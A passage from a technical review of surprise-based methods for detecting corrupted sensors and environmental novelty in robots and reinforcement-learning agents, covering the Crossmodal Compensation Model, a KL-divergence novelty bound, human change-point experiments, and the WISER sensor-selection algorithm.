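The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is the negative of the upper bound on surprisal that recurrent state-space models also train on. It rewards accurate reconstructions and, in this model, several accurate predictions, including where the hand will be next and whether it will be touching something. Lee and colleagues then freeze the trained model and train a policy by trial and error, using the model's hidden state as input.

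### What happened in the peg test

Lee and colleagues trained three policies for each model and ran each policy 50 times per condition, with a randomly chosen type of corruption at every step. They compared the full model with versions that lacked the distance loss or the force sensor. They also tested the Multimodal Factorized Model, an older design with a separate network to stand in for each missing sensor, and gave it the same detection method. The table gives success rates when the policy kept the corrupted input and when the model dropped it.

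| Model | Clean input | Depth kept | Depth dropped | Colour kept | Colour dropped | Force kept | Force dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 96.7% | 0.7% | 82.0% | 29.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 78.0% |
| No distance loss | 99.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% | 0.7% | 22.0% | 30.0% |
| No force sensor | 96.7% | 14.0% | 44.7% | 5.3% | 78.7% | – | – |
| Multimodal Factorized Model | 100.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50.0% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 57.3% |

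For the full model, dropping a corrupted depth image raised success from 1 to 123 of 150 trials. Dropping corrupted force readings didn't help. Success fell from 81.3% to 78.0%, a difference of only five trials, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may be ignoring force because the cameras supply much of the same information. But the policy must still use force to some extent, since corrupted force readings cut success from 96.7% to about 80%. It evidently relied on force much less than on depth, so corrupted force readings did less damage and dropping them could recover less.

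Force readings mattered more once the model had dropped another sensor. The version without a force sensor succeeded in 44.7% of trials after dropping a corrupted depth image, compared with 82.0% for the full model.

### Detecting a fault and coping with it

The version without the distance loss detected corrupted depth images perfectly (AUROC 1.00) but succeeded in only 3.3% of trials after dropping them. With corrupted colour images, it succeeded in 28.0% of trials when it kept the input and 0.7% when it dropped it. The Multimodal Factorized Model's success rate fell from 50.0% to 8.7% in the same test. Dropping a sensor moved the hidden state much further in these two models than in the full model, so the policy had to act on states unlike any it had trained on. The distance loss prevents this and lowers success on clean input by only 2.6 percentage points.

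An agent that works almost as well without the sensor can also use a stricter threshold for rejecting readings. AUROC does not measure how often a given threshold rejects good readings, but such errors should do this agent little harm.

*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) also separates detecting a fault from coping with it. The researchers gave a simulated four-legged robot one faulty sensor at a time and compared ways of finding it. They then repaired the suspect reading by substituting its normal value for that point in the stride or by subtracting an estimated bias. Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings identified only 8 of 37 faults. After repair, the robot walked successfully in 248 of 640 trials, slightly fewer than the 259 without repair.

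Ziegler and colleagues did better by looking for the sensor that was disturbing the robot's movements. Their monitor uses a simple model to predict the policy's joint commands from its inputs. It detects predicted commands that are abnormal for that point in the stride, then selects the sensor that contributes most to the abnormality. This identified 27 faults and raised the number of successful walking trials to 429, close to the 451 achieved when the monitor was given the faulty sensor. These diagnoses came from recordings of earlier trials. When the monitor had to find the fault while the robot was walking, 382 trials succeeded. A rival method that examines the inside of the policy identified more faults, 33, but led to fewer successful trials, 408. The rival did better on two other robots, so the ranking isn't settled. The poor result for unusual readings is more informative than the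 ranking, because a reading can be very surprising and still have little effect on what the robot does.

### Coping without detection

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 trains robots to cope with a missing sensor but does not address detection. It mostly concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) train a policy while repeatedly blanking out whichever input it depends on most. They tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks, with a 10% chance of losing all camera input each time the policy planned its next few movements. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials without the losses and 2 with them, while theirs succeeded in 15 under both conditions. *Factorizing Diffusion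 Policies for Observation Modality Prioritization* (2025) instead gives arm position priority over vision, which made policies far more robust to blocked cameras.

These policies have an easier problem than the peg-inserting arm because a blank input is plainly missing, whereas a corrupted one can look real. The problem is also easier in the tests by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, where a camera stops partway through a task and the policy is told so. They trained policies with missing views and also used a world model to predict what a lost camera would have shown. When NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 lost its two wider views 30% of the way through pick-and-place tasks, it kept only 16.5% of its successes without either measure and 62.2% with both.

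The world model also predicts the view from the wrist camera, which still works. If the predicted and real wrist images differ too much, the system stops using the predicted views for the rest of the task. It treats this surprise as a sign that the model is wrong, because the designers assume that the wrist camera is sound. In a separate comparison across all task types, the predicted views added about 10 percentage points when the wider views were lost early. Without training on missing views, the policy did poorly after an early loss even with the predicted views.

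### Repairing an image instead of dropping it

The Crossmodal Compensation Model discards corrupted images, even though they may still contain useful information. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to restore the image before it reaches the policy. When black lines covered half of each image, the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, fell from 90% to 2%. Restoration raised it to 87%. But the network also processes clean images, and on those it cut the success rate of a smaller model, SmolVLA, from 43% to 33%.

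That is a reason to detect corruption first and repair only the images that need it. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple filter on 300 simulated tasks in which noise and black patches appeared partway through. Repairing only the images that looked noisy or blocked raised the success rate by 7.0 percentage points. Repairing every image raised it by 6.7 points, so detection made almost no difference with a filter this mild.

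### Familiar images and trusted joints

The Crossmodal Compensation Model can drop only one sensor at a time, a limit that Zollicoffer and colleagues later removed for simulated driving agents. Lee and colleagues also tuned the model's thresholds on validation data that contained corrupted inputs, so a new kind of fault might produce a smaller error and go undetected.

A more basic limit is that reconstruction error can miss a familiar image that arrives at the wrong moment, like the garage in the middle of an open road. The model's prior is the same at every step, so it does not predict the next image from the arm's recent observations and actions. Conflict with the other sensors might still reveal an old image, but the colour and depth images come from one camera, so a frozen feed could freeze both and leave them in agreement. Lee and colleagues did not test a frozen feed.

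*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a frozen camera image can harm a robot's performance much more than a black one. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials when its main camera went black, and a newer GR00T model succeeded in 51.6%, but neither reached 10% when the image froze. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine out of ten trials with the main camera black and five out of ten with it frozen. When the wrist camera froze in simulation, the robots' commands were almost normal for the first 20 steps, then became badly wrong as the arm kept moving and the image stayed the same.

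A still image may mean that the camera feed has frozen or only that the robot has paused. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by checking whether the image changes as it should given the arm's motion. When they kept feeding a robot policy a single outdated frame, their system brought the arm to a safe stop in every trial.

This check relies on the arm's joint readings, and so does the Crossmodal Compensation Model, which assumes that arm position is always available and never tests it. Those readings can matter more than the images. *PredVLA* (2026) describes a small robot model that uses its prediction errors to correct itself. When half of the images used for correction came from an unrelated recording, its success rate fell by less than five percentage points. Replacing a quarter of the arm-position readings in the same way lowered the success rate by 4 to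 50 points, depending on the set of tasks.

A robot can use its camera to detect a bad joint reading if it has a model of what the camera should show. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) describes a real arm whose base joint was 10° off while its joint sensors showed no error. A world model trained on the wrist camera's images estimated the offset at 10.1°. Correcting for it reduced the arm's typical reaching error from about 37 mm to between 3.0 and 5.5 mm, which is roughly the arm's normal variation between reaches.

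## Game-playing agents: telling a changed world from a bad reading

Unlike the robot arm, which could check one sensor against another, a program that plays a video game usually has only the screen, so it can compare each frame only with its own prediction. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) treats a large mismatch as a sign that the game itself has changed. For example, a door may no longer open with its key, or the cars on a road may have turned invisible. The paper calls this a novelty, which it defines as a sudden and lasting change, absent from training, in what the agent sees or in how the world responds to its actions. After a novelty, the agent's policy is out of date, so the agent should either halt until a person has retrained it or adapt on its own.

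The paper covers only how to detect the change, not how the agent should respond to it. Later in 2025, Zollicoffer and colleagues used the same surprise score to reject faulty sensors. They treat a high score as a reason to discard the observation, whereas the earlier paper treats it as a reason to believe the observation.

### A threshold that the model computes

A detector with a hand-set threshold has an awkward problem here. Someone has to guess in advance how much surprise a novelty will cause, although a novelty is by definition something that nobody foresaw. Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the threshold with a quantity that the world model computes afresh at every step. Their agent is DreamerV2, an earlier version of DreamerV3 with the same history, prior, posterior and decoder. Write $h_0$ for an empty history, which the model receives in place of the real one. An observation then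 counts as normal if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid h_0, o_t)\big]$$

All three terms compare a belief with the full posterior, which uses both the history and the new frame. The left side is Bayesian surprise, or how far the frame moved the model's belief. The first term on the right is the divergence between the full posterior and a history-free prior, the belief the model would hold with neither history nor frame. It is large when history and frame together are informative. The second term, which is subtracted, is the divergence between the full posterior and a history-free posterior, the belief the model would form from the frame alone. It is small when the frame alone is nearly enough to reach the full posterior. Overall, the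 right side measures how much a model without any history would learn from the frame.

Suppose an agent in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle worlds on a square grid, has just turned the key in a door. Suppose also that $z$ has only two values, "open" and "shut", that the model would give each 50% without any evidence, and that the frame alone is clear enough to show which is correct with 99% confidence. The divergences below are in nats.

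| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "open" from history alone | 95% | 95% |
| Probability of "open" from the frame alone | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of "open" from both | 99.9% | 16% |
| Bayesian surprise (left side) | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Divergence from the history-free prior | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from the history-free posterior | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Right side | 0.68 | −0.06 |

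When the door stays shut, surprise rises about fortyfold and the right side of the inequality becomes negative. The history now contradicts the frame, so the full posterior ends up somewhere between them, further from what the frame shows than from knowing nothing. Surprise is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so an observation like this breaks the inequality however small the surprise is.

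The rule has a simpler meaning than its form suggests. If the model followed Bayes' rule exactly, and each frame depended on the history only through $z$, most of the terms would cancel and leave

$$p(o_t \mid h_t) \ge p(o_t \mid h_0)$$

An observation is then novel when the history makes it less probable than it would be with no history. In the example, the shut door is 8.5 times as probable without the history as with it. This ratio is the Bayes factor surprise from the wall example, with the empty history as the fresh belief, and the rule raises an alarm whenever the ratio exceeds 1. The rule therefore still has a threshold, though nobody has to tune it. That threshold suits an agent that considers a change as likely as no change. If the world changes at one step in a hundred, a ratio of 8.5 puts the probability of a change at only 8%. The rule can still work well in a predictable game,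 where the history normally makes the next frame far more probable than it would be with no history. It should do worse in a world where ordinary events are often unexpected.

A trained network only approximates this. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed. The inequality also depends on a well-trained model. Early in training, surprise exceeds the right side, so every frame counts as novel. Surprise falls below the right side only once the model has learned to use its history.

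### Fast, slow and failed detection

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of world: MiniGrid, Atari video games, and the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated bodies such as a walker and a four-legged robot, which the agents saw as images. They then moved each agent to changed versions of its world without retraining it, and recorded 300 episodes in each. (An appendix gives the amount as 50,000 steps instead.)

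Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly compared their method with RIQN, a recurrent implicit quantile network that Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021. RIQN uses an ensemble of five models to predict each feature of the next observation, then adds up the errors over time. It has two parameters that must be set by hand, which Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned. They also built a simpler detector from the world model their method uses. This detector compares the image decoded from the prior with the image decoded from the posterior, and it also needs a tuned threshold.

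In unchanged worlds, the bound had a false positive rate at or below 1% everywhere. RIQN averaged 27.5% on DeepMind Control and 30.8% on Atari, and reached 68% on a pole-balancing task. The bound was also several hundred times faster on Atari and over a thousand times faster on DeepMind Control, since it doesn't score every feature separately. However, "at or below 1%" covers a wide range. If the rate is per step, an agent that halts at the first alarm would stop about once every hundred steps at 1%, and once every ten thousand at 0.01%.

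The table gives some results for the bound in changed worlds. The delay is counted from the first step where the change was visible. The AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the robot arm tests, so 0.5 is chance. Zollicoffer and colleagues calculated it from the left side of the inequality, so it measures how well surprise alone separates changed worlds from normal ones.

| World and change | Average delay (steps) | AUC |
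|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars turn invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Walker: much longer thighs | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| Walker: strong image noise | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Kangaroo: player jumps to another floor | 9.9 | 0.79 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| Cartpole: much heavier pole | 49.2 | 0.77 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.71 |
| Quadruped: slightly more joint damping | 89.8 | 0.51 |
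| Quadruped: more joint damping | 112.9 | 0.51 |

Changes that immediately alter the picture are easy to detect. In Freeway, for example, the first frame after the cars vanish looks wrong. A heavier pole or a dead arm looks normal in any single frame and shows only in how things move, so detection takes longer. Comparing decoded images detected the dead arm faster, in 22.5 steps.

The method could not reliably detect extra damping, which resists the movement of the quadruped's joints. Surprise had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance, so the alarms that eventually came are hardly evidence of detection. RIQN and the image comparison did no better, with AUCs between 0.41 and 0.49. This is probably because each new prediction starts from a history that already contains the slower leg, which is also how a slowly drifting rangefinder gets past a Kalman gate.

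RIQN was better than the bound at detecting some of the weaker changes, although the bound raised fewer false alarms in unchanged worlds. RIQN detected weak image noise on the walker in 2.7 steps with an AUC of 0.88, and its AUC for the heavier pole was 0.89. Some of its speed probably comes from raising alarms so readily, but its higher AUCs don't depend on its alarm threshold.

Zollicoffer and colleagues count permanent noise in the images as a novelty, alongside longer legs and heavier poles, because it is lasting and the agent never saw it in training. But this kind of noise worsens only the agent's view, leaving the walker's body and the ground unchanged. The alarm is the same whether the world or the view has changed, so an engineer called to a halted robot would still have to find out whether to retrain its policy or replace its camera.

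The randomness of a policy's choices is not a reliable sign that the world has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to surprise, so an agent may act as confidently after a change as before.

### The back of a door

In a test that produced false alarms, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a MiniGrid puzzle, so that reaching it no longer completed the task. They counted only the agent's contact with this fake goal as truly novel. The bound's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for the image comparison and 0.21 for RIQN.

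Many of the alarms were unrelated to the goal. During training, the agent had always started on the left of the map and gone through a door to a goal on the right. Looking back would have wasted time, so the agent soon stopped doing it, and the world model's training data included very few views of the door from the far side. When the agent saw that view in the test, the model's surprise was high, although the door had not changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained an agent from both sides of the map, and accuracy rose to 0.91.

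Surprise can reveal a gap in the agent's experience as well as a change in the world. This gap arises partly because a policy visits fewer places as it improves at its task, which gives the model less to learn from. Zollicoffer and colleagues leave open whether an alarm caused by this gap is a mistake. It may be useful for an agent that halts, because being in an unfamiliar place is a good reason for caution, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the door had changed.

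More exploration fixed the problem only because the researchers knew which view was missing. When nobody knows, disagreement among an ensemble of models might help. Models trained without views of the back of the door would probably disagree about what is there, but all would confidently predict that a working key opens the door. The agent could then treat a surprise as a sign of a gap in the training data if the models had disagreed beforehand, and of a real change in the world if they had agreed. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test this, and models trained on the same narrow data can also agree on a wrong prediction.

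### Equal surprise, opposite responses

A novelty is permanent by definition, unlike a passing error. But the inequality uses only the current frame and the history before it, so a single corrupted frame could violate it, just as a broken door does. Every test episode contained a lasting change, so the results don't show how often a passing error would trigger a detection.

A changed world and a bad reading call for opposite responses. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) describes a game that included both cases. A hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per trial, and people placed a shield on the circle to block the next ball. In the change-point condition, the cannon stayed still on most trials but swung to a random new aim on 14% of them. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted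 only slightly, but 14% of the balls landed at random anywhere on the circle. A ball that landed far from the shield was equally surprising in both conditions, but it showed where the next balls would land only if the cannon had swung to a new aim.

Write $\delta$ for the prediction error, the angle between the ball and the predicted position. The player moves the prediction by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Nassar and colleagues give the ideal rate for oddballs, to a close approximation. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, set out the matching rule for change points:

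$$\text{change point:}\quad \alpha = \Omega + (1-\Omega)\,\tau$$

$$\text{oddball:}\quad \alpha = \tau - \Omega\,\tau = (1-\Omega)\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the uncertainty about the next ball that comes from not knowing the cannon's aim, and it plays the part of the gain in a Kalman filter. $\Omega$ is the probability that the latest ball came from the rare event, whether a change point or an oddball. In degrees, with $H$ for the frequency of rare events and $\sigma$ for the ordinary scatter of the balls, it is

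$$\Omega = \frac{H/360}{H/360 + (1-H)\;\mathcal{N}\big(\delta;\,0,\,\tfrac{\sigma^2}{1-\tau}\big)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density of the error if nothing unusual happened. The formula for $\Omega$ is the same in both conditions. With $H$ at 0.14, $\tau$ at 0.3 and a scatter of 10°, the rules give these results:

| Prediction error | $\Omega$ | Prediction moves (change-point rule) | Prediction moves (oddball rule) |
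|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2% | 3.1° | 2.9° |
| 35° | 50% | 22.7° | 5.3° |
| 45° | 94% | 43.2° | 0.8° |

The two rules nearly agree after a small error. After a 45° error, the oddball rule leaves the shield where it was, while the other rule moves it almost all the way to the ball. The oddball rule therefore moves the shield less after a 45° error than after a 10° one. ECMWF's old quality control treated distant readings similarly.

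Nassar and colleagues tested 39 people for 240 trials in each condition. They explained each condition beforehand and let the players practise with the cannon visible. Surprise had no consistent effect on learning across the two conditions combined, but it had a strong effect within each one. People learned more from surprising balls when the cannon changed its aim and less when it fired oddballs, as the rules prescribe.

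The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the players' scalps. The P300, a change in voltage roughly 0.3 to 0.7 seconds after an event, was larger after surprising balls in both conditions. A larger P300 was associated with more learning from change points but less from oddballs, and no signal had the same relationship to learning in both conditions. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with the idea that the brain registers surprise in one way and uses its knowledge of the situation to decide how to respond.

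Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, found the same reversal in 63 people who predicted colours instead of cannonballs. Yet many participants behaved much the same in both conditions even though the instructions had explained the difference, so knowing which kind of surprise to expect evidently doesn't guarantee the right response.

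Li and colleagues also asked people to reproduce each colour from memory. The reproductions normally leaned towards the colour the person had predicted, but they leaned less after a surprising colour, in both conditions. So people decided separately whether to believe a surprising colour and whether to learn from it. They relied less on their expectation when judging what they had just seen, even when they went on to ignore the colour in their next prediction.

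An artificial agent also needs to distinguish rare events from false readings. An oddball cannonball really landed where the player saw it, while a corrupted camera frame shows something that never happened. Neither should change the agent's long-term expectations, but a robot should still dodge a real ball that someone throws at it once.

### What waiting can settle

The players knew which condition they were in. An agent that doesn't know can learn something about it by waiting for more observations, like the robot in front of the wall. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025) explains that change raises the correlation between consecutive outcomes, while noise lowers it.

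In the cannon game, one more ball is usually enough to tell a change point from an oddball. Suppose that each occurs on 7% of trials, with the same scatter as before, and a ball lands 45° from the prediction. The two explanations are equally likely, since either could have put the ball anywhere on the circle. If the next ball lands in the same place, the odds are about 60 to 1 that the surprising ball was a change point. If it lands where the player originally expected, the odds are over 50 to 1 that the surprising ball was an oddball.

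Those odds depend on the agent already knowing how common each event is. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, present a model that learns the amount of noise and the speed of change together. The two estimates depend on each other because either can explain the same large errors. In the simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), a learner that could not represent noise mistook it for change, and learned faster as the noise grew, when it should have learned more slowly. A learner that could not represent change made the opposite error. A novelty detector that allows only for changes, or a gate that allows only for faults, could make the same kind of mistake.

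Whether a lasting change keeps causing surprise also depends on how the agent treated the first surprising observation. If it rejected the observation and kept its old prediction, a lasting change keeps causing surprise, whereas a glitch causes it once. If it accepted the observation, the pattern tends to reverse. Surprise falls after a lasting change because the next observation matches the new belief, while a glitch causes surprise again when the game returns to normal. DreamerV2 takes every frame into its history, so surprise may fall while the game is still changed. To test for persistence, such an agent would need to keep a copy of its old belief and compare new frames with that too.

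An agent cannot distinguish some causes of surprise by waiting. The effects of a permanently noisy camera persist, just as those of a longer leg do, and an unfamiliar door stays unfamiliar while the agent keeps looking at it. Telling these cases apart takes a different kind of evidence, such as another sensor, a deliberate movement or a record of what the model trained on.

The agent often has to act before the next observation arrives. One of the changes in MiniGrid puts lava around the goal, and an agent that takes another step to check whether the lava is still there may walk into it. Averaging the two explanations is not safe either. After the 45° error, a player who considered them equally likely and averaged them would move the shield 22°, where the next ball is unlikely to land under either explanation. The agent does better with an action that works tolerably well whichever explanation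 is true. Standing still in front of the lava wastes a few steps if the frame was a glitch, but it avoids ending the game if the lava is real.

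## Simulated driving with several sensors: keeping the least surprising ones

An agent driving a car has several sensors, while a game-playing agent has only the screen, so the driving agent can check a surprising sensor against the others. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer and colleagues use this to keep a simulated car driving when up to five of its seven sensors fail. They released the code under the name WISER. The agent, DreamerV3, isn't told which sensors have failed or how, so it has to work this out from surprise.

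Unlike the robot arm's Crossmodal Compensation Model, WISER can drop several sensors at once, and it measures surprise against a prediction made from the agent's recent observations and actions. It can therefore detect a familiar image that arrives at the wrong moment.

### The objective

Write $X_t$ for everything the sensors deliver at step $t$, and $S$ for a subset of it. WISER looks for the subset with the lowest Bayesian surprise:

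$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq X_t}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, S)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

For each candidate subset of sensors, the model blanks the others and computes the posterior from that subset alone. It keeps the subset whose posterior is closest to the prior. The policy then acts on a state drawn from that posterior, and the same state feeds into the history for the next step, so a rejected sensor affects neither the current action nor later predictions.

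The method depends on surprise rising with corruption. Zollicoffer and colleagues checked this by adding noise of increasing intensity in all their driving and navigation tasks, and surprise rose with it. They use different kinds of sensors, or different renderings of the same data, because a single fault is unlikely to affect them all equally. They don't rely on duplicate sensors because a fault that blinds one camera would probably blind an identical one.

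### Why the model has to practise with missing sensors

Blanking a sensor can be surprising too. An ordinary DreamerV3 has never received a black camera image on a sunny road, so blanking a faulty camera could be as surprising as the fault.

A policy can also perform worse with a blank sensor than with a faulty one. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) describes robot policies that trained on complete depth images and then ran on images with the holes that a real depth camera leaves. The worst affected succeeded 27.1 percentage points less often than a policy that had never used depth. Blanking the depth image lowered these policies' success rates by at least another 10 points. A policy learns during training how much to rely on a sensor, and that reliance largely persists afterwards.

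Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore blank sensors at random while the world model trains. At every time step, the procedure picks a number from zero to one less than the number of sensors, with equal probability, and blanks that many at random, so at least one sensor always remains. With seven sensors, it blanks three on average, so each is blanked about 43% of the time. The model receives all seven sensors in one-seventh of the steps and only one sensor in another seventh.

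Before WISER, *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) used the same kind of dropout to train driving policies, which then coped better with partial sensor failure but scored slightly lower once trained. The loss in performance can be much larger. When Shikada and colleagues dropped inputs at random on their two-armed robot, instead of targeting the input the policy depended on most, the policy failed on many tasks even with its cameras working.

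WISER's training seems to have avoided that. On six tasks, Zollicoffer and colleagues found that models trained with dropout learned more slowly at first but ended with similar or slightly higher scores, and with less variation between runs. This comparison covers only training, so it doesn't show how well the selection algorithm would work on a model trained without blanks, which is the problem dropout is meant to fix. Others could run that test, because GeighZ's *WISER* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers right-turn driving models trained with and without dropout.

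### Fourteen evaluations instead of 128

Seven sensors have 128 possible subsets, and the agent has to choose one at every step. WISER takes a shortcut:

1. Run the model once for each sensor, with the other six blanked, and record the surprise.
2. Sort the sensors from most to least surprising.
3. Go back to the full set, blank the most surprising sensor and record the surprise. Then blank the next one as well, and continue down the list.
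4. Keep whichever candidate from steps 1 and 3 had the lowest surprise.

This takes 14 runs of the model, or $2n$ runs for $n$ sensors. Zollicoffer and colleagues give the time complexity as $O(n \log n)$, which is the complexity of sorting the sensors, but running the model is the slow part.

If glare whitens only the front camera's image, that camera should be the most surprising sensor in step 1. Step 3 then blanks it first, leaving the six clean sensors as the next candidate. The second pass is needed because sensors that look plausible individually may not fit together. The project page by Zollicoffer and colleagues describes this pass as a test of whether the sensors combine into a coherent state.

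The printed algorithm never scores the full set of sensors, because step 3 blanks one before taking its first measurement. An agent with seven perfect sensors therefore still drops at least one. According to the main text, the agent gives up the full set only when some sensor is abnormally surprising, but the algorithm contains no such check. The last candidate in step 3 has every sensor blanked, though an optional depth limit can restrict how many sensors the step blanks.

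### Driving with failed sensors

The main tests used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The car has a forward camera, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances in three dimensions), a collision sensor and four overhead maps. One map shows the road and the vehicles on it, another includes traffic lights and signs, a third shows only the waypoints of the planned route, and the last shows everything. The simulator draws these maps directly, but a real car would have to build much of them from its cameras and lidar, so one faulty sensor could affect several maps at once.

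Zollicoffer and colleagues tested three tasks: stopping at a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. They corrupted between zero and five sensors in four ways. Gaussian noise changes each pixel at random, glare turns the whole frame white, jitter shifts the contrast or brightness, and latency repeats old frames for several steps. That makes 72 settings. Each data point covers 15,000 steps of driving, during which the agent's own actions determined what it saw next.

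The experiments compared WISER with an ordinary DreamerV3, a DreamerV3 trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and RME, from *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024). RME also trains on random subsets of sensors, but it has no way to decide which ones to drop.

The ordinary agent's scores fell most steeply, often to near or below zero. RME was more consistent but still did badly under glare and latency. Training on Gaussian noise helped against moderate Gaussian noise, but WISER did about as well there without that training. WISER kept the highest scores overall and lost only a little as more sensors failed, except under latency.

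The comparison with RME is less informative than it looks, because nothing in the WISER tests identified the failed sensors for RME. Peri and colleagues designed RME for failures that something else has already detected, so that the robot can leave the failed sensor out. With that information, their two-legged robot Cassie kept walking after losing a shin sensor, whereas cutting the power made it fall over. The WISER tests therefore show that choosing sensors matters, but running RME with the failed sensors identified would also have shown how close WISER's choices came to perfect ones.

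The size of WISER's advantage is also hard to judge, because Zollicoffer and colleagues report most of the results only as plots. At least one sensor was always unaffected, and even when five of the seven failed, two still worked, so there was always a good subset to find. On a real car, a power fault or a low sun could affect every camera at once.

A second set of tests used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated navigation tasks that record collisions and other unsafe events as a cost. The agent had three overlapping camera views and had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. WISER again scored highest under noise, glare, jitter and blocked views. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that filtering also improved the ratio of score to cost on all three tasks, though in their main text they call the ratio only competitive with the other methods.

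### What the search comparison tests

Zollicoffer and colleagues also searched every subset of sensors in CARLA, at several intensities of corruption. The scores with 14 evaluations mostly stayed close to those from the full search, which used 128. They conclude that surprise reliably ranks the sensors by usefulness.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both searches minimise the same quantity, so their agreement shows only that the shortcut loses little, not that the least surprising subset is a good one to drive with. The experimenters had corrupted some of the sensors themselves, so they could have checked this by comparing the chosen sensors with the clean ones. The paper doesn't report how often WISER kept a corrupted sensor or dropped a clean one.

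Neither search did well everywhere. Under Gaussian noise and jitter, scores sometimes dropped suddenly as the corruption grew stronger, particularly on the four-lane road. As latency increased, scores fell almost steadily on all three tasks. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this to old frames disrupting the order of events. Another probable reason is that an old frame, like the frozen feed in the empty corridor, causes little surprise when the scene has hardly changed, so the ranking has little basis for rejecting it.

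### Crafter: working sensors in a changed world

In a smaller experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues changed the environment while the sensors kept working. They used Crafter, a survival game seen from above in which the player gathers resources and fights off zombies. The agent received six renderings of the game, including a colour view, a greyscale view, a heatmap of dangers and a record of the player's health. The researchers then made one of three changes that the agent had never met in training: a yellow blob attacked like a zombie but looked harmless on the danger map, some cows began to behave like zombies, or all the grass turned bright yellow.

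Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the ordinary agent with one that always used the single least surprising rendering, and with one that also used the cumulative masking in step 3. Selecting renderings raised the scores, which the paper reports only in a bar chart. Cumulative masking seemed to work better for the yellow grass, which mainly affects the colour view, while a single rendering seemed to work better for the enemies, which affect most renderings. They offer this pattern as a hypothesis and say the experiment is outside their main scope.

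Yellow grass is still grass, so an agent that ignores the colour view loses nothing it needs. But a cow that attacks is a real danger, and the surprising renderings show it accurately. An agent that drops them goes back to a policy that learned to treat cows as harmless. It may still score better than an agent acting on inputs it has never seen, since a policy can respond to those in almost any way, but it hasn't adapted to the cows. The novelty detector the same group built for games would treat all three changes as reasons to halt or retrain.

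### Why the least surprising sensor may be the least informative

The rest of this section analyzes the objective and does not describe results that Zollicoffer and colleagues report. The analysis uses an exact Bayesian model whose hidden state is a single number. A trained network only approximates such a model.

Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1. A precise sensor with variance 0.1 and a vague one with variance 10 both return 1.5. The first two rows of the table show the results, with $d^2$ defined as in the Kalman filter.

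| Sensor | Reading | $d^2$ | Updated estimate | Bayesian surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 1.5 | 2.05 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| Vague | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Precise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Vague | 12 | 13.1 | 1.09 | 0.60 |

A 95% gate (3.84) accepts both readings of 1.5, so the model could use both sensors and rely mostly on the precise one. Minimising surprise keeps only the imprecise sensor, so the estimate barely moves.

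The problem is worse in the last two rows, where the precise sensor returns exactly what the model predicted and the vague one is 3.6 standard deviations off, far enough that the gate would reject it. The vague sensor still has the lower surprise. The precise reading narrows the belief without moving it, and that narrowing counts as surprise, as it did for the rangefinder that read exactly 10 m.

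Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, write the same divergence as a difference:

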